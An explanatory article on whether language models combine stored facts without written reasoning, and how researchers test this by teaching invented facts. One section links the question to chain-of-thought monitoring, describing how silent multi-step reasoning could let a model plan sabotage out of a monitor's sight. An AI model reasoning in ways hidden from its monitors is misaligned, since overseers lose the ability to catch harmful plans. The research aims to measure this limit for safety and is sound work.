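# Testing whether language models combine facts silently by teaching them invented facts

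## Facts, hops and answers given without written reasoning

In latent composition, a language model combines two or more stored facts without writing out any intermediate step. A model may have learned who performed the song "Imagine" and, separately, whom that man married, and still fail to name the wife of the song's performer when it has to answer at once. Researchers have measured such failures since about 2022, mostly with questions about real people and places. With real facts, however, the combined fact may appear in the model's training text, so the model could answer correctly without combining anything. One line of experiments avoids this problem by teaching models facts about invented people and places.

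A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers do most of this in pretraining, on an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on a much smaller set of texts, chosen for some purpose. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, and an experimenter can use it to teach a model a new fact by training it on sentences that state the fact. Here, a natural fact is a true statement about the world that a model learned in pretraining, and a synthetic fact is an invented statement about invented entities or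 relations that an experimenter taught it. Both are stored in the parameters, unlike a fact that the user types into the prompt, which the model can read directly.

### Triples and hops

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the order subject, relation, object, so one fact about the song "Imagine" becomes (Imagine, performer, John Lennon). The object of this fact is the subject of a second, (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Together, the two facts answer a question that recurs in this literature, "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?"

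Imagine is the head entity, the one named in that question. John Lennon is the bridge entity: he is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second, and the question does not name him. Yoko Ono is the answer entity. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same Imagine example but calls the three entities source, bridge and target. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) calls them head, bridge and tail, and uses "implicit reasoning" for composition within a single pass through the network.

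"Who performed Imagine?" and "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?" are one-hop questions, since a single stored fact answers each. The full question is a two-hop question. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, put this in terms of functions. If r₁ maps a song to its performer and r₂ maps a person to their spouse, the one-hop question asks for r₂(John Lennon) and the two-hop question asks for r₂(r₁(Imagine)). Both have the same value, but the second takes two retrievals. The notation works only if each relation yields one object, so Yang and colleagues keep to facts whose object is the only one or the best known. (Lennon married twice. Under this convention "spouse" still returns Yoko Ono.)

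A model can answer the two-hop question under two conditions. With chain of thought (CoT), it writes out its reasoning before it answers, such as "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono." Under the no-CoT condition, it must reply "Yoko Ono" without writing anything first. Because of how a language model's network is built, the two conditions require it to compute different things.

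### One pass through the layers

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends all these vectors through a fixed stack of layers, also called blocks. Llama 3 8B, a model that many of these experiments use, has 32 of them. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text into the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each position independently of the others, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it. For the token at position i, the vector h after layer l is

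h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields the probabilities for the next token. That is one pass.

Within a pass, information travels from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It never travels back down. A result that appears in a high layer can reach the low layers again only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom like any other piece of text. This is what CoT does for the Imagine question. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the second retrieval is an ordinary one-hop retrieval about a name that is there in the text. Without CoT, both retrievals have to fit into the pass that produces "Yoko". (The model generates "Ono" in a further pass, but by then it has already committed itself.)

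As far as anyone can tell, the facts in this stack sit largely in the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that an MLP has the form of a lookup table. Leaving out some constants, it computes f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the incoming vector, f is a simple nonlinear function, and K and V are two matrices of parameters. Each row of K responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the layer adds the matching row of V when that pattern is present. The researchers sampled 160 rows of K from a 16-layer model and gave human annotators the passages that triggered each row most strongly. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every row.

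Meng and colleagues tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which it predicts "Seattle", and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the prediction failed. They then restored internal states to their original values one at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring an MLP's contribution at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

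MLP layers seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, but not all of it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that attention usually extracts the wanted attribute from the subject's vector, and that the attention parameters themselves often hold the link between subject and attribute. The balance also differs between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) reproduced the MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong. For two-hop questions, it matters less which component stores a fact than that the fact is available in some layers and not in others.

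If that is so, the first fact must be stored in an earlier block than the second, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) explain in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Suppose the fact about the performer of Imagine is in block 20 and the fact about Lennon's spouse is in block 10. By the time the pass has arrived at "John Lennon", it has already passed the block that stores the fact about his spouse. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, a random pair would be in the right order about half of the time, and more often if the model stores some facts in several places. So if order were the only problem, the model should get roughly 50% of two-hop questions right, and an accuracy far below that needs some other explanation as well.

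Biran and colleagues looked for the two retrievals inside working models. They took the internal vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine", inserted it into an unrelated prompt that asks for a description, and checked whether the model then described John Lennon, the bridge entity. This method recovered the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered the two-hop question correctly. For questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer entity became readable at the end of the prompt at about layer 17. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same sequence in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on abstract symbols. The bridge entity had formed by layer 5, and the answer emerged in higher layers.

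Biran and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer of the same prompt and let the pass continue, which in effect ran the vector through the middle layers a second time. This produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong. That figure is generous, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked. Still, the result suggests that in many failures the model has the information it needs but reaches the bridge entity too late to use it.

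### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave the failure its usual name in 2022, the compositionality gap. A two-hop question that a model gets wrong tells little if the model never learned who performed Imagine. The measure therefore starts from those two-hop questions whose two one-hop questions the model answers correctly, and takes the share that it nevertheless gets wrong:

compositionality gap = (number of two-hop questions with both one-hop answers right and the two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (number of two-hop questions with both one-hop answers right)

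In a made-up example, a tester asks a model 200 two-hop questions and the one-hop questions behind them. For 120 of the two-hop questions, the model gets both one-hop questions right. It answers 48 of those 120 correctly and 72 wrongly, so the gap is 72 ÷ 120, or 60%. Dividing by all 200 would give 36%, but that number falls whenever the model knows fewer facts, which hides how often it fails to combine the facts it does know. Some researchers report the complement, here 48 ÷ 120, or 40%, as *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) does. If the model also gets 10 of the remaining 80 two-hop questions right, those answers don't enter the calculation, but they should make the tester a little suspicious, since the model reached them without showing that it had both facts.

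*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports large gaps on four tasks of 100 examples each. Two tasks were factual (from a park to its country to the capital, and from a book to its author to the author's birth year), one was translation and one was arithmetic. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. It did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. The two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about either to show how much of the improvement comes from the writing. Balesni and colleagues tested the leading models of their time on real-world questions from Biran and colleagues,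 and also found a difference between accuracy with and without CoT. There were signs that the difference narrows as models grow.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test with 20 two-hop chains. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops correctly, but only 12 of the combined questions. Models in this test typically erred by giving the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The matching error for Imagine would be "John Lennon". Such an answer is consistent with the model completing the first retrieval but not the second, though a model that misread the question might also give it.

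### Why it bears on oversight

Much of the interest in no-CoT answers comes from AI safety, where one proposal is to have an automated monitor read a model's CoT and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that this can work because a transformer can pass information from its late layers back to its early ones only through the text it writes, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through that text. The two-hop question concerns the shortest such chain. If models had to write out even the step from Imagine to John Lennon, then planning a serious act of sabotage would presumably take a great deal of writing, which would show a monitor much of what the model was doing. If models can combine facts silently, they can do more reasoning that a monitor can't read. Korbak and colleagues grant several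 weaknesses in this inference, including that some harmful acts may take little reasoning and that a CoT can look harmless while the relevant reasoning happens elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that a change in training or architecture could make reasoning unreadable. Balesni and colleagues also doubt that trivia closely resembles the dangerous cases, in which the relevant facts may already be in the prompt. Still, a firm result on two hops would set a lower bound on what a model can do without writing.

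Questions about Lennon cannot produce that result, so experimenters invent facts, teach them to a model in separate documents, and then ask a no-CoT question that requires combining two invented facts, or an invented fact and a natural one. No pretraining text contains the combined answer, so a model that gives it more often than chance cannot be repeating something it has read.

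## What questions about real facts leave uncontrolled

A model that immediately answers the "Imagine" question with "Yoko Ono" may have combined the two facts, but it may instead have learned the answer from a pretraining sentence that calls her the wife of the man who sang "Imagine". It may also associate the song with her name because many articles mention both, or name her because she is the most likely guess for any question about a musician's wife.

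The last three are shortcuts, or routes to the right answer that bypass the bridge entity. Counting such an answer as composition produces a spurious success. Several routes can also contribute to one answer. Yang and colleagues expected Llama 2 models to use a mixture, from matching words that often occur near each other to real two-hop reasoning. They looked for signs of both hops inside the models on 45,595 prompts and found them together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. For up to 23% of question types, the figure was above 80%. But they did not claim that the two-hop route decided the answer, so finding the bridge entity inside a model does not rule out a shortcut.

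### Answers and associations from pretraining

To rule out that a model memorized the whole answer, a tester would have to search its pretraining text for the combined fact. Most developers don't publish that text, and a search could miss some of the many ways to word the fact. Ofir Press and colleagues tried to get around this by pairing facts that people seldom combine, such as a celebrity's country and that country's telephone calling code. They judged which pairs were rare without counting how often each appeared in text.

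A later paper by largely the same group as the Llama 2 work, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), searched a public pretraining corpus for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer. The corpus, Dolma v1.5, has about 4.4 billion documents, and 85% of Press's questions had at least one match. Every question had a match when the answer was a capital or a country's rounded latitude or longitude, but only about a fifth did when it was the country's name in Urdu. A matching document need not state the combined fact. A latitude, for example, is just a number and can appear in an article about a celebrity for unrelated reasons. The 85% figure therefore overstates how many answers a model could have memorized, but it does show how many questions could be answered from memory or association.

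Yang and colleagues then built a dataset called SOCRATES, in which the head and answer entities should never have appeared together. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose relations that people rarely combine, such as a person's birth year and the winner of a Nobel Prize in that year. They also dropped questions whose head and answer were linked in a second, more ordinary way. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984, the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but a model asked for the host country might say "United States" simply because she is American.

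About 100,000 questions were left at this point. The researchers searched six public training corpora, with roughly 4.8 billion distinct documents, and kept a question only if no document mentioned both its head entity and its answer entity under any of their names. About 32,000 questions remained. The researchers then thinned out those with a year as the bridge entity, which outnumbered all the others, and this left 7,232.

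This is probably the best control for memory and association that natural facts allow when the pretraining text is secret, but the six corpora are only a proxy for the tested models' actual training data. For the questions with a country as the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues repeated the check with Google Search, which covers about 400 billion documents. Only five models still had 30 or more usable questions, and their scores fell by a reassuringly small average of about 3% in relative terms. However, a web search can't reveal whether a developer generated training text from a database like Wikidata, which could state the combined facts outright. The researchers think this unlikely because scores on SOCRATES were low overall, but that argument doesn't apply to the country questions, where scores were high.

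The check could be exact for OLMo 7B, because its developers published its pretraining text in the order the model saw it, along with 557 snapshots taken during training. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point, the head and answer never appeared in the same training sequence, and a correct guess was unlikely. The model answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after it had learned both one-hop facts. This comes close to observing composition emerge from natural facts, but the evidence is limited to 13 questions and one small model.

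### Likely guesses

A model can also get an answer right because few other answers are plausible. Biran and colleagues devised a filter for this. They gave each model two incomplete versions of each of their 82,020 questions, and removed a question for that model if it answered either version correctly. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the head entity, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is presumably naming someone famous. "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation, and a right answer there suggests a direct link between the song and her name. The filter removed 10% to 14% of the questions, leaving between 70,334 (for Llama 3 70B) and 74,056 (for Pythia 12B).

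The filter can err in both directions. A model could read "The spouse of Imagine" as a clumsy form of the full question and retrieve Lennon, then Ono. The filter would then discard a question the model had answered by combining facts. The filter can also miss associations, because the researchers looked only at the answer the model gave to each damaged prompt. An association may be too weak to produce "Yoko Ono" from such odd wording but still make the difference when the question is complete. Yang and colleagues object that Biran's filter overlooks associations between head and answer. That seems a little harsh, since the version without the relation is meant to catch them, but I wouldn't expect it to catch most of them.

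Yang and colleagues used a variant of the same filter on SOCRATES. One of their examples concerns Turid Balke, who was born in 1921, the year for which Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Qwen 2 72B correctly named Einstein as the winner in Balke's birth year. But it also completed "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to" with Einstein's name, so the question did not count. The model may have combined the two facts, but its correct answer is not enough to establish that. Because the filter deletes the head entity from the prompt, it also misses shortcuts that rely on other knowledge about that person. For example, a model with only a vague sense of when Balke lived could narrow down the list of laureates without retrieving 1921.

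Models can also guess facts from names. The name "University of Washington" suggests that the school is in the United States, so a question about its country's national anthem requires only one real hop. Yang and colleagues therefore asked two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either succeeded. The International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, passed this check. But the best models in the study are stronger than these two and may pick up on hints they missed.

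### What the filtered questions show

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models on SOCRATES and told them to fill in a blank without explaining the answer. Their score is one minus the compositionality gap. They left out guessable questions, and also answers in which the model wrote the bridge entity first or listed several candidates.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
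|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The remaining questions have a city (33) or a university (58) as the bridge entity, too few for a stable score. The overall score therefore mostly reflects the questions about years, and a dataset made up mostly of country questions would have made the same models look excellent at silent reasoning. With CoT, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, and its score varied much less with the type of bridge entity. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" didn't help, and it scored 6.1%.

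The low score for years may not reflect any composition. A model that has learned only the decade of someone's birth and picks a laureate from that decade will be right about one time in ten. Partial information can't explain the score for countries in the same way, since a model that has learned only that a university is in Southeast Asia still has about ten anthems to choose from. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that pretraining text combines facts about countries more often, which trains models to compose them.

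Models scored about three times as high on a comparison set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of the controls. Shortcuts may not explain all of that difference, because entities that often appear together also tend to be famous, and models may be better at combining facts about famous entities.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested nine leading models on Biran's questions in *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and the later version raised the number to 19. Each model received 1,500 randomly chosen questions. The researchers applied Biran's filter in the later version, and they scored only questions for which the model knew both facts. They left out models that reason in writing by default, since a tester can't always stop them.

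The first version's breakdown by category was more striking than the overall gain from CoT. Without CoT, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0% in about half of the question categories, while with CoT it had at least some success in most of them. (A 0% may rest on few questions, since the 1,500 questions were spread across many categories.) Models may be able to compose some kinds of facts and not others, or they may hardly compose at all, with their successes coming from categories whose facts appeared together in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation but presented it as speculation, and the data fit both. Higher scores don't show which explanation is right either. Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of a newer set of natural two-hop questions, but better composition and better memory could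 both have contributed.

### Which routes invented facts close

An experimenter who invents the facts also controls every document that states them. In one example from Balesni and colleagues, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay comes from a city called Showing. If no training document mentions Russ and Showing together, the model had no chance to memorize the answer or to associate the two through these facts. Anyone with access to the relevant training file can search it to check this, so the tester doesn't need a proxy corpus or a web search.

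Guessing is harder to rule out, because the invented names are made of words and name parts that appear in the pretraining data. In one experiment, Balesni and colleagues give the example of a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, born in Finland. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could name the capital of her birth country without having learned anything about her. The researchers say shortcuts are impossible in this experiment, which is convincing for her invented fondness for the programming language Scala but less so for her country. Assigning names at random would remove the hint on average. A tester could also ask the same questions before teaching the facts and count only the improvement.

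A similar problem arises when some answers are more common than others. In a hypothetical test with 100 invented people and ten possible birth cities, a model that picks a city at random scores about 10%. But if 30 of the people were born in the same city, a model that always names that city scores 30% without using the question. The chance level, which is the score of a model that knows the possible answers but not which one is right, must therefore account for how often each answer occurs.

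If the facts about Russ and Hay appear together in one training document, a model can learn to link "Russ" directly to "Showing". Balesni and colleagues suspect this is why models do better after such training. A strict test keeps the two facts in separate documents.

### Why success counts for more than failure

If a model answers well above chance without CoT, and the experimenter has controlled for names, answer frequencies and document layout, composition is almost the only explanation left. A failure is much harder to interpret. It may be spurious, meaning that the model can compose facts but gets the question wrong because of how the experimenter taught them. The training data may have presented each fact in too few forms, or fine-tuning may have stored the facts differently than pretraining does.

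Researchers usually check that a model knows both facts by asking the same question with chain-of-thought (CoT). A correct answer shows that the model has learned the facts well enough to use them in writing, but not that it stored them in a form it can chain within a single pass.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of that difference in a small transformer. They trained it on every one-hop fact, and on two-hop examples built from only some of those facts. It learned to answer new two-hop questions as long as the second fact came from the group used in the two-hop examples. When the second fact had only appeared on its own, the model failed, even though it answered the one-hop question correctly. They then trained the upper layers further on these same single facts, but fed them in as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, even without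 any added two-hop examples. The model had therefore already stored the facts, but its original training had not taught the upper layers to use them. A large language model may differ in this respect from a toy model trained on abstract symbols, but the result shows that a complete failure can depend on how the facts were taught.

The first version of Balesni and colleagues' paper reported that models failed to combine two invented facts, and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation of language models. The researchers later found that models could combine an invented fact with a real one, and they dropped the word "curse" from the title.

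## How an invented-fact test is built and scored

The experiment that suggested a "curse" has a simple design, and Balesni and colleagues released its data and code, so it can serve as a recipe. It starts with 693 triplets of invented entities. Each triplet consists of a head, a bridge and an answer entity, always joined by the same two facts: the first person's spouse is the second person, and the second person's birth city is the third entity, as in (Russ, Hay, Showing). (Unlike a triple, which describes one fact, a triplet like this one describes two.)

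The researchers split the triplets into 450 that they call demonstrated and 243 that they call undemonstrated. The model trains on the one-hop questions for all 693. For the demonstrated triplets it also trains on the two-hop questions and their answers. The two-hop questions for the undemonstrated triplets stay out of training and serve as the test. If Russ belonged to the undemonstrated group, his triplet would be used as in the last column:

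| Question | Reply | Demonstrated (450) | Undemonstrated (243) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ's spouse? | Hay | Training | Training |
| In which city was Hay born? | Showing | Training | Training |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (CoT) | Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. | Training | Test |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (no-CoT) | Showing | Training | Test |

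An instruction before each two-hop question tells the model whether to answer step by step or directly, and its wording is the same in training and testing.

Fixed templates turn every question and reply into 30 differently worded pairs. A demonstrated triplet contributes all four types to the training set and an undemonstrated one contributes two, which gives

450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 54,000 + 14,580 = 68,580

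training pairs. Of these, 41,580 state a single fact. The other 27,000 are two-hop examples, half of them with CoT and half without.

### The reasons for each ingredient

Each pair is a separate training document, so for an undemonstrated triplet no document links "Russ" directly to "Showing". For a demonstrated triplet, the two-hop examples contain such a direct link, which the model could memorize, so only the undemonstrated triplets can test composition.

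The order of the names within a document matters too. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training text gave the description first, but almost never when it gave the name first. A model that had only read "Hay is the spouse of Russ" might therefore be unable to get from Russ to Hay, and would fail the two-hop question for a reason unrelated to composition. In the recipe, every one-hop question names one entity and the reply gives the next, so both facts run in the direction that the two-hop question needs.

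The use of paraphrases also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Taken out of context* (2023) taught GPT-3 descriptions of seven invented chatbots, for example that one called Pangolin answers in German, and tested whether the model would then behave like the chatbot named in the prompt. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it did so at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 different wordings instead, the rate reached 17%. A model that sees one sentence repeatedly may learn the sentence without learning the fact. Berglund and colleagues then used 30 wordings for each of their director and composer facts, and Balesni and colleagues used the same number.

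Pairing names with facts at random keeps a name from hinting at its fact, the way "Virtanen" hints at Finland. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a language model wrote the names and descriptions for Berglund's facts, and the researchers then paired them at random so that the facts wouldn't conflict with pretraining text or be contaminated by it.

Balesni and colleagues chose names that are each a single token in Llama 3's tokenizer. A correct answer is then a single prediction with a single probability, which is easy to score. The researchers can also compare the model's internal vectors with the token for the bridge entity. Because many single tokens are ordinary words, some of the names are very odd. The data include people called Virgin, View and Just, and cities called Active and Nobody. It is hard to say whether the existing meanings of these words make the facts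 harder to combine, but a test with natural-looking names would remove that doubt. The names are also only guaranteed to be single tokens for Llama 3, while the experiment also covers Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which use different tokenizers.

Without demonstrations, a model might fail because it had never had to answer this kind of question immediately or did not understand what sort of reply the tester wanted. The researchers also hoped that 450 examples would push the model to learn a general method for combining the facts. When they left the CoT examples out of training, the model became much worse at two-hop questions with CoT, although it still knew the single facts.

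The no-CoT two-hop examples may not teach a model to combine facts, because the model can reduce its training loss to zero by memorizing 450 links like the one from Russ to Showing, without learning to go through Hay. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of one-hop and two-hop examples, with only one two-hop fact per bridge entity, may give the model too little incentive to combine facts.

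### Checking that the model knows both facts

The first check is to ask the one-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues reuse questions from training, which makes the check weak because a model can pass by completing a memorized sentence. Berglund and colleagues test with questions and sentence fragments that they kept out of training. *Position* (2025), a paper on combining separately fine-tuned add-ons to a language model, does the same in its two-hop experiments, which use 50 templates for each relation and hold some back for the test.

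A good result on new wordings shows only that a model can recall a fact. In the chatbot experiments of *Taken out of context*, the smallest models could learn to recite a chatbot's description in reply to unfamiliar prompts but were relatively poor at acting on it.

The CoT check makes up for much of the weakness of the one-hop check, because the model has to recall both facts when answering a question it has never seen. A model that had only memorized question-and-answer pairs would have no memorized answer to give.

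### Deciding which answers count

Balesni and colleagues restricted the output of Llama and Qwen, whose parameters are public, to valid answers. A tester can do this by ignoring the probabilities of all other tokens and taking the most probable name that remains. This prevents a model from losing points for a refusal or a stray remark, and it makes the chance level easy to define because every answer is one of the options. The researchers did not restrict GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini this way, so those models could score below chance by naming something that is not on the list. They also put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which should at least make the expected kind of answer clear.

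A model may also reply "Hay, Showing" even when told to answer directly. This amounts to a very short chain of thought, so Balesni and colleagues reject answers that state the bridge entity.

How much this rule matters depends on how generous the scoring is otherwise. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-hop questions about real facts and counted a reply as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in its first ten tokens. The model scored 54%. When Shi also rejected replies that named the bridge entity or a competing answer, the score fell to 35%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 51% to 30%. A strict rule can reject a few correct replies, such as "Showing, where Hay was born", which names the bridge only after giving the answer. But losing these is better than counting written reasoning as silent reasoning.

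### Accuracy and the chance level

Suppose the 243 test questions have 50 possible cities as answers, each equally common. (The number 50 is only for illustration.) A model that guesses among them will be right 2% of the time, which gives an average of 243 × 0.02 = 4.86 correct answers.

If the guesses are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(243 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2.2. The probability of guessing at least 9 correctly is 5.7%, and the probability of guessing at least 10 correctly is 2.6%. A model therefore needs 10 correct answers, an accuracy of 4.1%, to score significantly above chance at the usual 5% level, and 12 at the stricter 1% level.

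With 243 questions, the test is fairly sensitive. A model that could compose the facts for one question in twenty and guessed the rest would get about 17 right and nearly always pass the mark. With only 20 questions, it would need 3 correct answers, or 15%, and a model with a weak ability to compose would usually miss that. An accuracy of exactly zero is also worth investigating, because a model guessing evenly among 50 cities would get all 243 questions wrong less than 1% of the time. A zero would suggest that there are many more possible answers or that the model is making a systematic error, such as naming the bridge entity.

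These figures count triplets. Asking each question in 30 wordings gives 7,290 replies, but they are not independent guesses. A model that has come to link Russ with Showing by accident will probably name Showing in most of the wordings, so treating each reply as a separate guess would make such accidents look significant.

A tester can also design the test to lower the chance level. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) includes a two-hop test in which the prompt itself contains some people's birth years and statements about who was born in the same year as whom. The test uses three people instead of two because this lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 33.3%. In a test of taught facts, adding more cities also lowers the chance level and takes almost no extra work.

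### What loss adds

Accuracy depends only on the model's top choice. If the right city moves from thirtieth place to second, accuracy stays the same. The loss registers that change, because it depends on the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer:

loss = −ln p

A model that assigns a probability of 1 to the right answer has a loss of 0. One that spreads its probability evenly over 50 cities has a loss of −ln(1/50) = ln 50, or about 3.91.

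A model could give the same city a probability of 10% on every question, give the correct city 6%, and split the rest among the others. Its top choice would always be the same city, so it would be right on about 1 question in 50, which is chance. But its loss would be about 2.8, well below 3.91, because it gives the correct city three times the probability an even guess would. The model has learned something about the answers that can't be detected from its accuracy.

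In one variant of the experiment, Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a triplet into one training document, separated by facts about ten other triplets. Llama's accuracy fell to chance, but its loss stayed better than chance. The model could have learned a weak direct link between head and answer in that variant, so the better loss need not mean partial composition. A lower loss shows that the model has some information about the answer, but the tester still has to rule out shortcuts. When the two facts are in separate documents and the names are random, few shortcuts are left, so even a small improvement in loss would be good evidence of composition.

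However, ln 50 is too crude a baseline for real data. If 30% of the test people came from one city and the other 49 cities shared the rest equally, a model that predicted cities using only these frequencies would have a loss of about 3.34 and seem to beat chance. A model that put a fifth of its probability on words that are not cities, and spread the rest evenly over the 50 cities, would have a loss of 4.14 and seem worse than chance, although neither model's predictions would use any information specific to Russ.

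Balesni and colleagues avoid both errors by computing the loss a second time on shuffled answers. They keep the questions and the answers as they are but match them at random, so that the question about Russ may now come with the birth city of somebody else's spouse. A model that has learned only which cities are common, or which words are cities, does equally well on both versions. The difference is what the researchers call the loss advantage:

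loss advantage = loss on shuffled answers − loss on correct answers

The advantage is zero on average for a model that cannot match answers to questions, and positive for one that can to some extent. For the model with the favourite city, the shuffled loss would be about 4.0 and the advantage about 1.2.

Shuffling the answers works here because every answer is a city. If a test mixes questions about cities with questions about years, shuffling can assign a year to a question that asks for a city. Any competent model gives such an answer a very low probability, so the shuffled loss rises sharply and the model gains an advantage merely for understanding the question. To prevent this, the tester has to shuffle within each type of question.

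Berglund and colleagues used a closely related method. They compared the log-probability of the correct name (the loss with its sign reversed) with that of a random name from the training data, over 30 pairs and three training runs for each model size. They found no significant difference with a t-test, which compares averages, or with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and might have detected a gain limited to a few names. The main drawback of all such measures is that they require the loss on arbitrary answers, which Balesni and colleagues could compute only for Llama and Qwen. Their results for the two GPT-4o models therefore rest on accuracy alone.

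### What to look for in a study of this kind

- The two facts of a test question are in separate documents, run in the direction that the question needs, and join names that the researchers paired at random.
- The researchers say whether the bridge entities in the test also appear in two-hop training examples. In the recipe above they do not, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, make this an explicit condition of their test. A study that lets them appear sets an easier task.
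- The model can state both facts in wordings that it did not see in training, and does well on the same two-hop questions with CoT.
- There is a score from before the model learned the facts. When Shi reused a version of the test by Balesni and colleagues in which the second fact is real, models that had not yet learned the invented facts already got 8% to 9% of the two-hop questions right. Anything up to that level is guessing, whatever the theoretical chance level may be.
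- There is a realistic ceiling. In the same test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B answered only 66% and 67% of the questions correctly when Shi named the bridge entity outright, so a two-hop score of 33% would be about half of what was possible.
- The scoring rejects answers that depend on a written bridge entity, and the chance level takes account of how common each answer is.
- The number of distinct test facts is large enough for a low score to mean something, and the study gives the loss as well as the accuracy.
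- The researchers report more than one training run and more than one moment in training. Zhang and Chen trained a transformer that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, and its accuracy on two-hop questions first rose and then declined, while it could still recall both facts. A single measurement at the end would have missed the best result.

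## Results when both facts are invented

The recipe above is a fully synthetic test because both facts behind each test question are synthetic. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered every one-hop question correctly. It also did well on two-hop questions about the undemonstrated triplets when it used CoT, but scored 0% when it had to name the city immediately, without CoT. Balesni and colleagues averaged these results over three training runs. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also had high accuracy on single facts and on two-hop questions with CoT, but only chance-level accuracy on two-hop questions without it.

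Llama probably scored zero because there were many cities to choose from. If all 243 test questions had different answers, a model guessing at random among them would get one right on average, and none right about 37% of the time. The zero can't come from answering "Hay" instead of "Showing", because the researchers restricted Llama's output to the possible answers.

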